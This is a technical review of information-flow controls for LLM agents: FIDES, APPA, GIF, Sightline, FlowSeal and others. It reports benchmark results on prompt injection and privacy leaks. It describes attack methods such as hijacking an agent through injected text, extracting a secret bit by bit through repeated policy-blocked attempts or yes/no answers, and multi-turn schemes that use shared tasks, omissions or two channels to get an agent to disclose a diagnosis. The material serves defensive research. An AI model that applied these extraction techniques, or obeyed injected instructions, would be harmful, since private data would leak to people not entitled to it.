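FIDES enforces a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take the steps the agent actually carried out and treat them as a fixed program. If that fixed program ran on different secrets, its public results would have to be the same. In symbols, let d₁ ≈ d₂ mean that two states of the stored data agree on everything public, and let g be the combined effect of the steps carried out from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires

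g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ ≈ d₂.

Noninterference would compare g(d₁) with the outcome of the run the agent would really have made from d₂, which might consist of other steps.

Suppose, for example, that the user tells the assistant to cancel next week's company car if the letter advises against driving. The employer's booking system has a cancel command that takes no arguments. The assistant learns that the letter does advise against driving and issues the command. The check on readers examines a call's arguments, and this call has none, so the call goes through and the employer sees the cancellation. Explicit secrecy holds because the command, taken as a fixed program, has the same effect whatever the letter contains, but noninterference fails because the assistant would not have cancelled the car without the advice.

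Costa and colleagues state that FIDES restricts explicit flows of information but not implicit ones. A copied diagnosis is an explicit flow, while the cancelled car is an implicit one because the choice of action reveals the information. Their model also excludes timing and the length of network packets.

They chose the weaker property because they consider noninterference too restrictive. They argue that enforcing it would essentially bar an agent from calling any tool that may write public data after calling one that may read secrets. An assistant that had opened the letter could do very little for the rest of the session. TaintDroid, which tracks private data on phones, uses the same compromise, as do web browsers.

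In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show that the stronger property is more achievable than this suggests. They designed a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that write and run their own code. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Under this property, secrets can affect whether a program finishes, but nothing else. For example, if a decision based on a secret would add a message to a public conversation, the program stops. To avoid this, a developer can make a temporary copy of the conversation, ask about the secret there and then discard the copy.

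On a set of simulated banking tasks, their agent completed about as many as CaMeL did with its policies switched off. It resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs that included one. But it relied on permission to reclassify untrusted data as trusted, and the attacks tried to hijack the agent. The results show that noninterference can coexist with useful work, but not how much work an agent could still do if many of its decisions depended on secrets, as they would for an assistant that handles medical letters.

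The guarantee in FIDES also depends on correct policies and labels, including the labels that tools attach to their results. It further assumes that attackers do not control the model and cannot see what goes to it or comes back. The provider therefore counts as trusted and may receive the full letter. Costa and colleagues mention that a developer could apply policies to model queries as well as tool calls. If the provider were not in the letter's reader set, such a check would keep the letter away from any model on the provider's servers.

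### Thirty yes/no answers

Limited answers make FIDES more useful, but each one can release a little information, and these small amounts add up. Suppose the letter contains a nine-digit patient number. There are 10⁹ possible numbers, counting those that begin with zeros. A planner could ask whether the number is below 500,000,000 and then halve the remaining range with each further question. Thirty yes/no answers would be enough to identify the number, because 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824, which is more than 10⁹. With lists of 16 options, eight answers would be enough, because 16⁸ = 2³². These figures come from arithmetic, not from an experiment with FIDES.

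The type labels do not prevent this. In any lattice, joining a label to itself gives the same label, so 30 yes/no answers from the letter together have the same label as one, and a policy that accepts one answer would accept all 30. A limit per answer therefore has to be combined with a limit per session, and the surrounding program has to count how much each source has released. If the agent can return to the letter the next day, the count has to carry over. FIDES could support such a count, since Costa and colleagues note that policies may examine the history of labelled calls, but they do not describe a counter.

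Garby and colleagues found a related weakness in CaMeL. When CaMeL's policy check blocks a program, ordinary code outside the label tracking lets the agent try again. Whether the check blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and an attacker can use repeated attempts to extract the whole secret. Garby and colleagues also criticise the small answers in FIDES because, on a given run, an auditor can't tell an intended release from a leak of the same size.

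Even when bits are counted strictly, limiting them does not protect some short secrets. Answering "Does the letter mention epilepsy?" takes only one bit, but that answer is what the user most wants to keep from the employer. A limit on bits works best for long secrets such as passwords, account numbers or whole paragraphs.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that some of CaMeL's developers had published a year earlier. *AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Attackers' instructions appear where an agent would normally encounter untrusted text, such as the body of an email. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, the benchmark uses fixed checks on the environment's final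 state, such as whether an email was sent, rather than a second model to determine whether the user's task or the attack succeeded.

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES because its planner could still reveal untrusted text and act on it. With suitable policies switched on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against either agent after a manual review, though AgentDojo's own checks recorded three against FIDES. The review excluded blocked calls that AgentDojo had counted as successes, actions the policy permitted, and attacks that only changed the wording of a reply, such as a hotel recommendation.

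Agents completed far fewer tasks with the policies in force. The table gives simple averages over the four environments, calculated from the published figures, so the last digit can differ from the published averages.

| Tasks completed without an attack | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic agent, policy checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
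| FIDES, policy checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that, under the same enforcement, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With checks off, FIDES was 6.3 points behind the basic agent with o1 and 23.7 points behind with GPT-4o. The gap was larger with GPT-4o because that model often mixed up the names of hidden values or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have.

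For a developer who currently runs an unprotected agent, the relevant comparison is between the first and last rows. Adopting FIDES with its policies would have lowered the score by about 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. Both models date from 2024, and the smaller drop with o1 suggests that part of the loss comes from planning mistakes that better models avoid.

Another part comes from the policies themselves. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment, as the policy requires. CaMeL has a similar problem. In tests by Garby and colleagues, it completed 37.5% of the banking tasks with its policies on, about half its rate without them. Completion rates may fall further on longer tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has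 longer workflows and includes helpful instructions from third parties, the kind of text these policies treat as suspect.

A simple agent that hid all untrusted text and could never reveal it also stopped every attack, even without policy checks. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking environment and found that 97 would generally fail against any agent that plans before it reads untrusted data. The plan never includes the call the attacker needs, so the architecture stops these attacks without the labels.

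For the user with the neurologist's letter, the tests do not show how often FIDES would let an assistant send the sentence about Thursday while keeping back the diagnosis. They measured resistance to attackers, and for email they used the either-or policy, under which a trusted request can override the reader set. The agent hid only untrusted values, whether or not they were confidential. Costa and colleagues also left out constrained decoding, which they considered unnecessary for most of the tasks.

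In one banking task, an agent had to find the price of a New Year's gift, but the transaction descriptions were hidden. Only one transaction took place on 1 January, so the agent guessed that it was the gift and gave the right amount.

### Planning around the policies

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like the one above are unfair to FIDES. These comparisons give the protected agent no human help but let the unprotected agent act as if someone had approved every step. Real products often ask the user before an agent does anything with consequences. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, therefore count how many approvals each agent needs and how many tasks it finishes without any.

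Labels let an agent finish more tasks without asking for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks without an approval. The same agent finished 35.5% when it had to ask only about calls that failed a policy check, and FIDES finished 50.1%. This is a persuasive argument for FIDES if developers would otherwise require approval for everything, but if they would have let the agent act freely, using FIDES means fewer completed tasks.

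Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner receives the tools' policies and the label of its own context. Before it reveals a hidden value, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted data. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions separately. The enforcement code is the same as in FIDES, so it still blocks a planner that misunderstands the policies.

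| Model | Finished without approval: FIDES | Finished without approval: Prudentia | Total approvals: FIDES | Total approvals: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The totals are averages over five runs and count only approvals in tasks the agent completed. Prudentia did worse than FIDES with GPT-4o and much better with GPT-5, the newest model in the test. With GPT-5 and unlimited approvals, Prudentia finished 80.0% of tasks and FIDES 78.9%, so Prudentia's main gain was that the agent interrupted the user less often. These figures assume that users approve what they should and stop every attack, which is optimistic for people who see such prompts all day.

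The extra planning costs money. On the workspace tasks with GPT-4o, costs averaged about 1.0 cent for the basic agent with policy checks, 1.7 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

Prudentia asks users to vouch only for whether data can be trusted. Kolluri and colleagues considered also letting users lift a document's confidentiality restrictions once, but decided against it because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Vouching for a document can still make it easier to disclose, because Prudentia uses the either-or policy for tools that send data. If a user vouches for the clinic's letter, the context stays trusted after the agent reads it, and the agent can then send the employer a message based on the letter without asking for approval.

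Microsoft has built experimental versions of these controls into two products. Its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, can hide untrusted values and query a quarantined model. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, uses coarser labels. It treats content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. So far it checks only selected GitHub tools. It keeps one label for the whole context and updates that label with every tool result. Once the agent has read a stranger's bug report and a private file, in either order, the policy stops it from posting to a public repository, even if the post is unrelated to the file.

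## Why restrictions accumulate over a long session

Label creep affects any system that keeps one label for a whole context, as Copilot CLI does, because sources can only add restrictions to that label, not remove them.

Suppose each tool call independently has a 5% chance of returning restricted data. After n calls, a single context is still unrestricted with probability 0.95ⁿ.

| Tool calls | Probability that the context is still unrestricted |
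|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

The 5% rate is an illustrative assumption. At that rate, in a session of 50 calls, about 65% of the calls would on average return restricted data or run in a context that earlier data had already restricted. Real sessions are less regular. An assistant that sorts medical post is restricted as soon as it reads the first letter, while one that looks up bus times may never be restricted.

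With reader sets, the restrictions can keep tightening after the agent reads its first sensitive document. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) proves that a label made of a reader set and a trust level can tighten at most |U| + |T| − 1 times, where |U| is the number of people and |T| the number of trust levels. With ten people and two levels, the maximum is 11. The paper also proves that if a label blocks a message, further reading by the agent can't unblock it.

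Suppose the assistant in the letter example has opened the neurologist's letter, and the user then asks it to send a friend the bus times from the station. The timetable is public, but the message inherits the label {user, clinic}, so the policy blocks it. FIDES can postpone this by hiding the letter from the planning model, but only until the task requires that model to read it.

### Why every input counts

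Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token collect information from itself and the tokens before it. Token t gives token i the weight

a(t,i) = exp(s(t,i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(t,j)),

where s(t,i) is a score for how relevant token i appears to be, and the sum runs over all tokens up to t. An exponential is never zero, so every earlier token gets at least a small weight. Some models have layers that cover only a window of recent text, but information from outside the window can still arrive through the tokens in between. Each token the model writes also becomes part of the input for the next one.

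The letter can therefore affect every word of the message about buses. It may make no difference, or it may lead the model to add that the friend should do the driving. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats tracking labels through a model as unsolved and argues that, for now, a system can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. FIDES does this for the whole context. Girrens and Wang's SPA joins the labels of everything a step uses with the label of the conditions under which the step runs.

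However, data that could affect a model's output does not always do so. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined language model calls in open-source programs that insert data into a prompt template. Between 12% and 14% of the inserted items did not reach the output, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them or refused the request. Most labels in those programs were therefore justified. The share that does not reach the output may be higher in a long agent session, where the surrounding program resends everything the agent has read.

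### Dividing the work among agents

A developer could give the medical letters to one agent and the messages to friends to another, instead of tracking influence more precisely. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much dividing data this way can reduce label creep. Their simulator, which contains no language model, represents agents as points in a network and a task as up to 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others.

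The simulator assigns the calls to agents at random and marks some calls as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call becomes restricted, and so does any agent that receives or merely relays the data. Agents keep their restrictions until the task ends. The loss for a task is

L = restricted tool calls / all tool calls,

where a call counts as restricted if it introduces sensitive data or runs while the agent is already restricted.

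Gregory and colleagues compared ten layouts: four standard networks, five random ones, and an ideal layout for each task. In the ideal layout, two agents have a direct link only if one needs the other's results. They define a layout's excess loss as its loss minus the ideal layout's loss. The table shows the standard networks with five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20. The link counts follow from the descriptions of the networks.

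| Layout | How agents communicate | Links | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | Directly with every other agent | 10 | None |
| Ring | Through two neighbours | 5 | About 3 points |
| Hierarchy | Through two managers and a supervisor | 7 | About 4 points |
| Star | Through one orchestrator | 5 | About 5 points |

The star layout does worst because everything passes through the orchestrator. Once the orchestrator has relayed one sensitive result, it can spread the restriction to every agent it sends context to. This is a problem because a single coordinating agent is a natural way to organise such a system. Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between loss and density, the share of possible links that exist, was −0.96. That is strong, but it rests on only nine points. Gregory and colleagues left out the ideal layout because it changes with every task.

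Raising the number of agents from five to 20, with ten sensitive calls per task, also reduced the loss in every layout. With 20 agents and 20 calls, each agent makes one call on average, so a restricted agent has few other calls to lose. But a mesh of 20 agents has 190 links to monitor, while a mesh of five has ten. Grouping the sensitive tools under a few agents reduced the loss as well, though it widened the gap between the poorer layouts and the ideal.

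As a compromise, Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks and mention one type that needs on average 70% fewer links than a mesh. That average includes networks in which some agents cannot reach each other. The connected network they tested had only 30% fewer links than a mesh.

The loss measure does not show how much work a real system would fail to finish. The simulation counts reading a second medical letter in a restricted context as a loss, even though an agent can do it without trouble. A single blocked email, on the other hand, can ruin a task in which every other call succeeded. The simulation also has only two levels of sensitivity, draws the dependencies between calls at random, and leaves out models that change their plans after a refusal and users who approve exceptions. Gregory and colleagues plan to test real workloads later. The order of the layouts seems more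 likely to hold in real systems than the sizes of the differences between them.

Even in the ideal layout, restrictions blocked some calls, because information stays restricted when one agent passes it to another. In the letter example, if the agent that writes to the employer needs Thursday's date from the agent that reads medical letters, the letter's restriction still applies to the date.

### Labels only from the inputs that mattered

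Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues propose in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* that a reply should inherit labels only from the inputs that influenced it. According to Costa and colleagues, the system identifies those inputs and then has the model write the reply again using only them. For the message about buses, the second attempt would use the timetable but not the letter, so the reply could have a public label.

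Rewriting the reply is safer than only deleting a label. The system uses an estimate to choose the inputs, but the guarantee against copying is deterministic. The model cannot copy from the letter if the second call omits it and no remaining message repeats it. The choice to omit the letter may still reveal something about it, because the system read the letter before deciding.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested two variants of their method. One uses retrieval to select material for the prompt, and the other uses a nearest-neighbour language model, which bases its predictions partly on similar stored examples. They compared both with a baseline in which the model itself predicts the label. In an agent setting, their method improved on this baseline in more than 85% of cases. This doesn't mean that 85% of the labels were correct, and improving on a model's own label predictions is a weak standard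 for a security control.

The method also only computes labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out that it does not enforce any privacy checks, so a developer would still need policies like those in FIDES. The method would not help with Friday's message to the employer either. Better tracking removes mistaken restrictions, but the date of the appointment does come from confidential correspondence, so a correct influence test would keep the restriction.

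### Measuring influence inside the model

*GIF*, short for Geometric Information Flow (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), uses the model's internal calculations to estimate how much a passage influences the output. The measure is how much the next token Y would reveal about a small random shift U in the numbers that represent the passage when it enters the model. This is the mutual information I(U;Y), which is zero if the shift has no effect on the output.

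Calculating this exactly would take too long for a large model, so they approximate the model near the given prompt by a simpler channel, for which

GIF(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)WJ.

Here τ is the variance of the shift and I is the identity matrix. J describes how the model's internal state responds to a small change in the passage, W turns that state into a score for each possible next token, and p lists the resulting probabilities. A passage gets a high influence score if small changes to it change these probabilities a lot. In one example, an agent evaluates a job application that contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction and 27 bits to the employer's own criteria.

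Štorek and colleagues prove that

I(U;Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. They checked the proof with Lean. The guarantee is local, since it covers only very small shifts around the letter as written. Replacing "epilepsy" with "migraine" is not a small shift, and the theorem does not limit how well the employer could tell the two apart.

In practice the guarantee is also probabilistic, because the system estimates influence from random probes. The published formula requires at least 402 probes to keep the estimate within 10% of the true value with 99% probability. Štorek and colleagues found that far fewer probes rank the tokens almost correctly. With a single probe, the rank correlation with the exact calculation was 0.957, but the scores were far from the exact values. A system that uses only the ranking can therefore run with little computation,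 but the proven limit on leakage doesn't apply to it.

Štorek and colleagues ranked tokens by their influence on each action and counted how many of the top 50 came from a hidden instruction or from private data. They then measured how often this count was higher for a run with a violation than for one without, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Benchmark | Type of violation | GIF | Attention-based method (RTBAS) |
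|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB | Prompt injection | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | Disclosure of private data | 0.75 | 0.57 |

These are averages over six models. GIF was clearly weaker on confidentiality, the problem in the letter example. Its confidentiality score ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 depending on the model. The test also assumed perfect knowledge of which tokens were private.

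In a more practical version, GIF picks out the most influential passages and a second language model decides whether to allow the action. This approach performed between 0.97 and 1.22 times as well as giving the second model the whole record. On the two prompt injection benchmarks, it used 63% to 73% fewer tokens when GIF selected a single passage. It might also work for closed models, because accuracy on AgentDojo hardly changed when Štorek and colleagues computed influence with a small model instead of the agent's own, which was up to 200 times larger. But this version again leaves the final decision to a language model, whose judgement the theorem does not cover.

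### What a missed influence costs

Xu and colleagues show a weakness in methods like GIF, which is that sensitivity almost disappears when a model is confident, even if the passage fully determines the answer. Suppose the assistant answers yes or no to whether the letter advises against driving. With two possible answers, the term diag(p) − ppᵀ scales with p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if the model is undecided and about 0.001 if it is 99.9% sure. The measured influence therefore falls about 250-fold, although the answer comes from the letter in both cases. Such confidence is common. Qwen3-8B, an open model, gave a single token more than 99% of the probability for about one output in five.

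Removing an input to see whether the reply changes has a different weakness, which is that it can miss duplicated information. If the diagnosis is in both the letter and Monday's memory note, removing either one leaves the reply the same, so removing one item at a time would wrongly suggest that neither affected the reply. This is a serious problem because agents routinely copy information into summaries, notes and calendars. On duplicated content, Xu and colleagues found that such tests scored between 0.54 and 0.69 on the scale in the table above, which is little better than chance in the worst case.

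Their own tool, Sightline, records how much attention each input receives as the model produces its output. Attention alone does not show which inputs the model used, because a model can attend heavily to text it does not use, and text that gets very little attention can still determine the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate use. It then sets its threshold using other labelled calls, so that it misses no more than a chosen share of real influences, such as 1%.

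Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on 19,672 input-output pairs from programs not used in its training. It missed about 1% of the real influences and removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. Each call took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. In one agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels without letting any attack through. This looks like the most useful of the influence measures so far, though its guarantee holds only on average and assumes that calls resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker who writes text to avoid detection would break that assumption.

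Removing a necessary label can do much more harm than keeping an unnecessary one. With an unnecessary label, the user has to approve a harmless message or send it personally, but if a necessary label is missing, the assistant can send the diagnosis to the employer. Anything derived from the mislabelled text also lacks the restriction, including notes that the assistant saves for later sessions.

Small error rates also add up over a session. If 50 steps each pass on something from the letter, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing the label, the probability of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. These numbers are again illustrative, and the real figure could be lower because, as Xu and colleagues note, misses at the same point in a program tend to occur together.

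### Following influence through memory

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs influence across several steps and sessions. It examines an agent's records after the agent has acted, so it can't block Friday's email, but it could show the user that the email drew on the letter.

1. While the agent works, NeuroTaint records each tool call in a graph. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels of its sources with it, and restores them when a later session retrieves the text.
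2. For each outgoing action, it looks for traces of those sources. It searches for a unique code that it added to the source, then for shared sequences of characters, and then for similar meaning. It also compares long documents in smaller pieces.
3. If it finds no trace, it gives a language model two versions of the history, one with neutral text in place of the source. The model judges whether the agent would still have taken the action.

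The character search could catch a quotation from the letter, and the comparison of meanings could catch a paraphrase. The last step covers implicit flows, such as the cancelled company car. The guarantee is statistical at best, because the comparison uses fixed similarity thresholds and the confidence score in the last step is the model's own uncalibrated estimate.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information from a source reached or influenced an action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, was 0.928. Of its 13 misses, ten involved repeated paraphrasing, recall from memory or similar weakening of the original text. Auditing a recorded run took 0.25 seconds on average.

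In the same test, FIDES had an F1 score of 0.522, with 92 misses and 106 false alarms, but these results are not very informative about FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it. Many of the false alarms came from scenarios in which an agent read a source and later acted without using it, and FIDES restricts such actions on purpose. The FIDES baseline raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. It also lost its labels between sessions, whereas the published design allows tools to label what they store. NeuroTaint's false alarm count may be too low, because the harmless scenarios used a similarity threshold of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60.

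The results are still useful for Cai and colleagues' main purpose, which is to investigate what an agent has done, because an auditor can check 16 false alarms by hand. But a system that used the same judgements to remove labels in advance would have let restricted information through in 13 of the 200 cases.

### Disposable branches

APPA treats everything in a context as a possible influence on the output and tries to keep restricted material out of the main context. An agent can read a restricted document in a temporary branch and then discard the branch. Garby and colleagues' temporary copy of a conversation works similarly.

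The branch begins with a copy of the main context and its current label L. Anything it reads restricts only its own label. A branch can end in one of three ways:

- The agent abandons the branch. The main context receives nothing and keeps the label L.
- The branch returns a value v with its ordinary label. The label of the main context becomes L ∧ label(v), where ∧ keeps only the readers common to both and the lower of the two trust levels.
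- The branch returns a cleaned value or one in a fixed format, such as a yes/no answer or a number within set limits. A rule written in advance determines the value's label.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that activity inside a branch cannot change the label of the main context. This deterministic guarantee holds whatever the model does, provided the labels are correct and the control software works correctly. It covers only labels, so an observer might still learn something from how a branch ends. For example, if the assistant abandons a branch only when the letter mentions epilepsy, an observer who sees that nothing came back can infer that the letter mentions it.

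The branch has to start before the assistant reads the letter. If the letter is already in the main context, the branch inherits the letter's label, because otherwise the assistant could remove restrictions by opening a branch. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo actions taken inside it, such as sending an email.

One test scenario clearly illustrates label creep. An agent has to confirm that an employee's personnel file exists, log the check, and send a routine email to the whole company. The agent can no longer send the email if it reads the file in its main context, but it can if it reads the file in a branch and then abandons that branch.

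This scenario comes from Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks that Kravchenko and colleagues designed alongside APPA. They also used 24 tasks from an existing benchmark, AgentThreatBench. Across 6,600 runs with three models, they compared APPA with two configurations of FIDES and with unprotected agents.

| | APPA | FIDES configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Bench-Corp: tasks completed | 87–91% | 36–46% |
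| Bench-Corp: attacks that succeeded | 0% | 26–35% |
| AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | 64–77% | 24–74% |
| AgentThreatBench: attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0–31% |

The ranges cover three models, with and without a prompt that encouraged unsafe behaviour. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out many of Bench-Corp's rules, such as a requirement to send something only once. The large gap on Bench-Corp therefore shows little about what a carefully configured FIDES could do. On AgentThreatBench, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, both FIDES configurations completed more tasks than APPA, though neither stopped every attack.

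A better test of branching compares APPA with and without it. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks, but only 56.5% when Kravchenko and colleagues removed the branches. When they instead removed the list of possible remedies that APPA offers after blocking an action, completion fell to 35%. No attack succeeded in either case. Branching therefore seems to let the agent complete many more tasks, at least when the tasks are designed to need it.

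For Friday's message, a branch could return only the appointment date, much as the quarantined model does in FIDES. But Kravchenko and colleagues stress that a fixed format does not make a value public. If the date keeps the label {user, clinic}, the main context becomes restricted as soon as the date enters it, and the policy blocks the email unless a rule allows the employer to read the date.

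## Who decides that a disclosure is allowed

Software can check a rule that lets the employer read the date of the scan, but someone has to supply that rule. The user wants the employer to know only the date, and the letter's label doesn't help because it covers both the date and the diagnosis.

### Contextual integrity

Researchers often approach this question through contextual integrity, a theory that treats privacy as the proper flow of information rather than as secrecy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues that people should gather and share information in ways that fit the setting and follow its norms of distribution. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a patient who may properly discuss their physical condition in a medical setting, but not their salary. Such norms are older than the theory,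 and Nissenbaum (2007) cites the confidentiality rules of lawyers and doctors as examples.

The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters, which *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists as the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which someone shares the information, such as confidentiality or a legal duty. A flow is proper only if all five fit the norms of the setting.

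In the letter example, the user is always the subject, and the assistant sends the information on the user's behalf. The other three parameters vary.

| Information | Recipient | Transmission principle | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Clinic | In confidence, for treatment | Yes |
| Date of absence | Employer | Notice that an employee owes | Yes |
| Diagnosis | Employer | None that the user has accepted | No |
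| Advice not to drive | Employer | Safety at work | Disputed |

The label {user, clinic} records only who may receive the data, so it cannot express a condition such as safety at work. The remark about driving shifts is the hard case because it hints at the diagnosis, but an employer who assigns those shifts has a good reason to know that the user can't take them. The user might agree that the employer should know and still prefer to raise it in person.

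*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the theory to tool calls. Sharing a postal address may be appropriate when arranging a delivery but not when requesting product support, even though the agent has legitimate access to the address in both cases. The paper also requires that each disclosure be necessary for the task, so the assistant should leave out the time of the scan if the employer only needs the day.

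None of this specifies which norms a program should enforce. According to *Privacy Conductor*, Barth and colleagues translated legislation into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and their system took the resulting norms as input. Later researchers asked people to judge short scenarios, which shows what a population finds acceptable but not what a particular user wants. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that developers often reduce contextual integrity to a fixed list of secrets or to regulatory compliance, and lose what is distinctive about it. The criticism is fair, but ordinary code can enforce only what somebody has written down. Any control outside the model will therefore use a reduced version of the theory, unless it leaves the judgement to another model.

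### Interpreting the rule inside or outside the agent

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* compares a release check outside the agent's model with instructions that the model itself interprets. In its main example, an agent holds a man's mental health diagnosis and his former wife tries to obtain it. The attacker can send messages over several rounds of conversation but cannot alter the agent or its tools. The paper counts paraphrases, confirmations and revealing actions as leaks, as well as copied text. It does not cover prompt injection or side channels.

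The strongest existing instructions came from SPR, a project that used simulation to improve attacks and defences against each other. They require the model to check who is asking, seek the data subject's consent and wait for an authentic reply before sharing or refusing. But this procedure starts only if the model recognises a request for information, and the paper's new attacks don't look like requests. They present the disclosure as part of a shared task, get the agent to reveal facts through what it leaves unchanged, or use two channels to separate the request from the disclosure.

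The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the system registers each sensitive record with its owner, category, text and authorised recipients.
2. Software tracks which records the agent reads. A summary inherits the restrictions of all its sources.
3. When the agent tries to send or share something, the software identifies the recipient. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and blocks messages to blacklisted ones.
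4. For anyone else, a separate model receives the relevant protected records and the proposed message. It answers SAFE or BLOCKED and does not see the conversation.
5. After a block, the agent can rewrite the message or ask the owner to authorise the disclosure.

In symbols, content c may go to destination d only if

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE,

where ℓ gives the label, ⊑ means "may flow to", and declassify is the separate model's answer. The paper proves that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless that model wrongly answers SAFE. The proof is short because it excludes the hard part.

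The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked under each attack, across three runs of 105 scenarios with DeepSeek-V3.2. The last column covers harmless requests that required no sensitive information.

| Defence | Shared task | Omission | Two channels | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, first version | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
| SPR, second version | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
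| SPR, third version | 51.8% | 69.7% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| PrivacyLens instructions | 89.9% | 67.7% | 43.8% | 56.8% |
| FAN, a model that filters outgoing messages | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

FlowSeal leaked far less than any of the alternatives and completed almost as many harmless requests as the best of them. The later SPR instructions resisted SPR's own attacks better than the first version but did worse against the new attacks, so more elaborate rules did not protect against attacks in general. FAN's result suggests that having a second model make the judgement is not enough either. FlowSeal's checker can compare the message with the protected records, while FAN judges the outgoing message without tracing where its contents came from. The researchers also tested only the half of FAN that filters output.

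The outside check still depends heavily on a model. When the researchers made the checker block everything, the agent completed none of the harmless requests, partly because the simulated owners ignored every request for authorisation. When the checker approved everything, the agent completed 79.4% of them, but 24.9% of items leaked in the shared-task attack. Removing the instructions that tell the agent how FlowSeal works raised the leak rate in the same attack from 0.5% to 8.8%, although the paper describes them as not critical to security. The checker mostly fails on paraphrases. An attacker might also get the agent to include text that misleads the checker, which the tests do not cover.

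In a test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the omission attack leaked 34.7% of items under a model-based checker that could only advise the agent, and none under FlowSeal. That test counted only verbatim leaks. In the simulations, FlowSeal added about 1.7 cents to the cost of each run and 37% to the running time. None of the alternatives tracked labels, so the comparison does not show whether FlowSeal is better than FIDES. The paper also describes the model as performing FIDES's policy checks, but in Costa and colleagues' design ordinary code performs them.

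FlowSeal did much worse in a further test where the requests were legitimate and the owners consented whenever the agent asked. It disclosed 32.7% of the authorised items, compared with 61% to 67% for the SPR instructions and 85.6% for FAN. Its agent asked for consent less often, about 0.7 times per run instead of roughly once.

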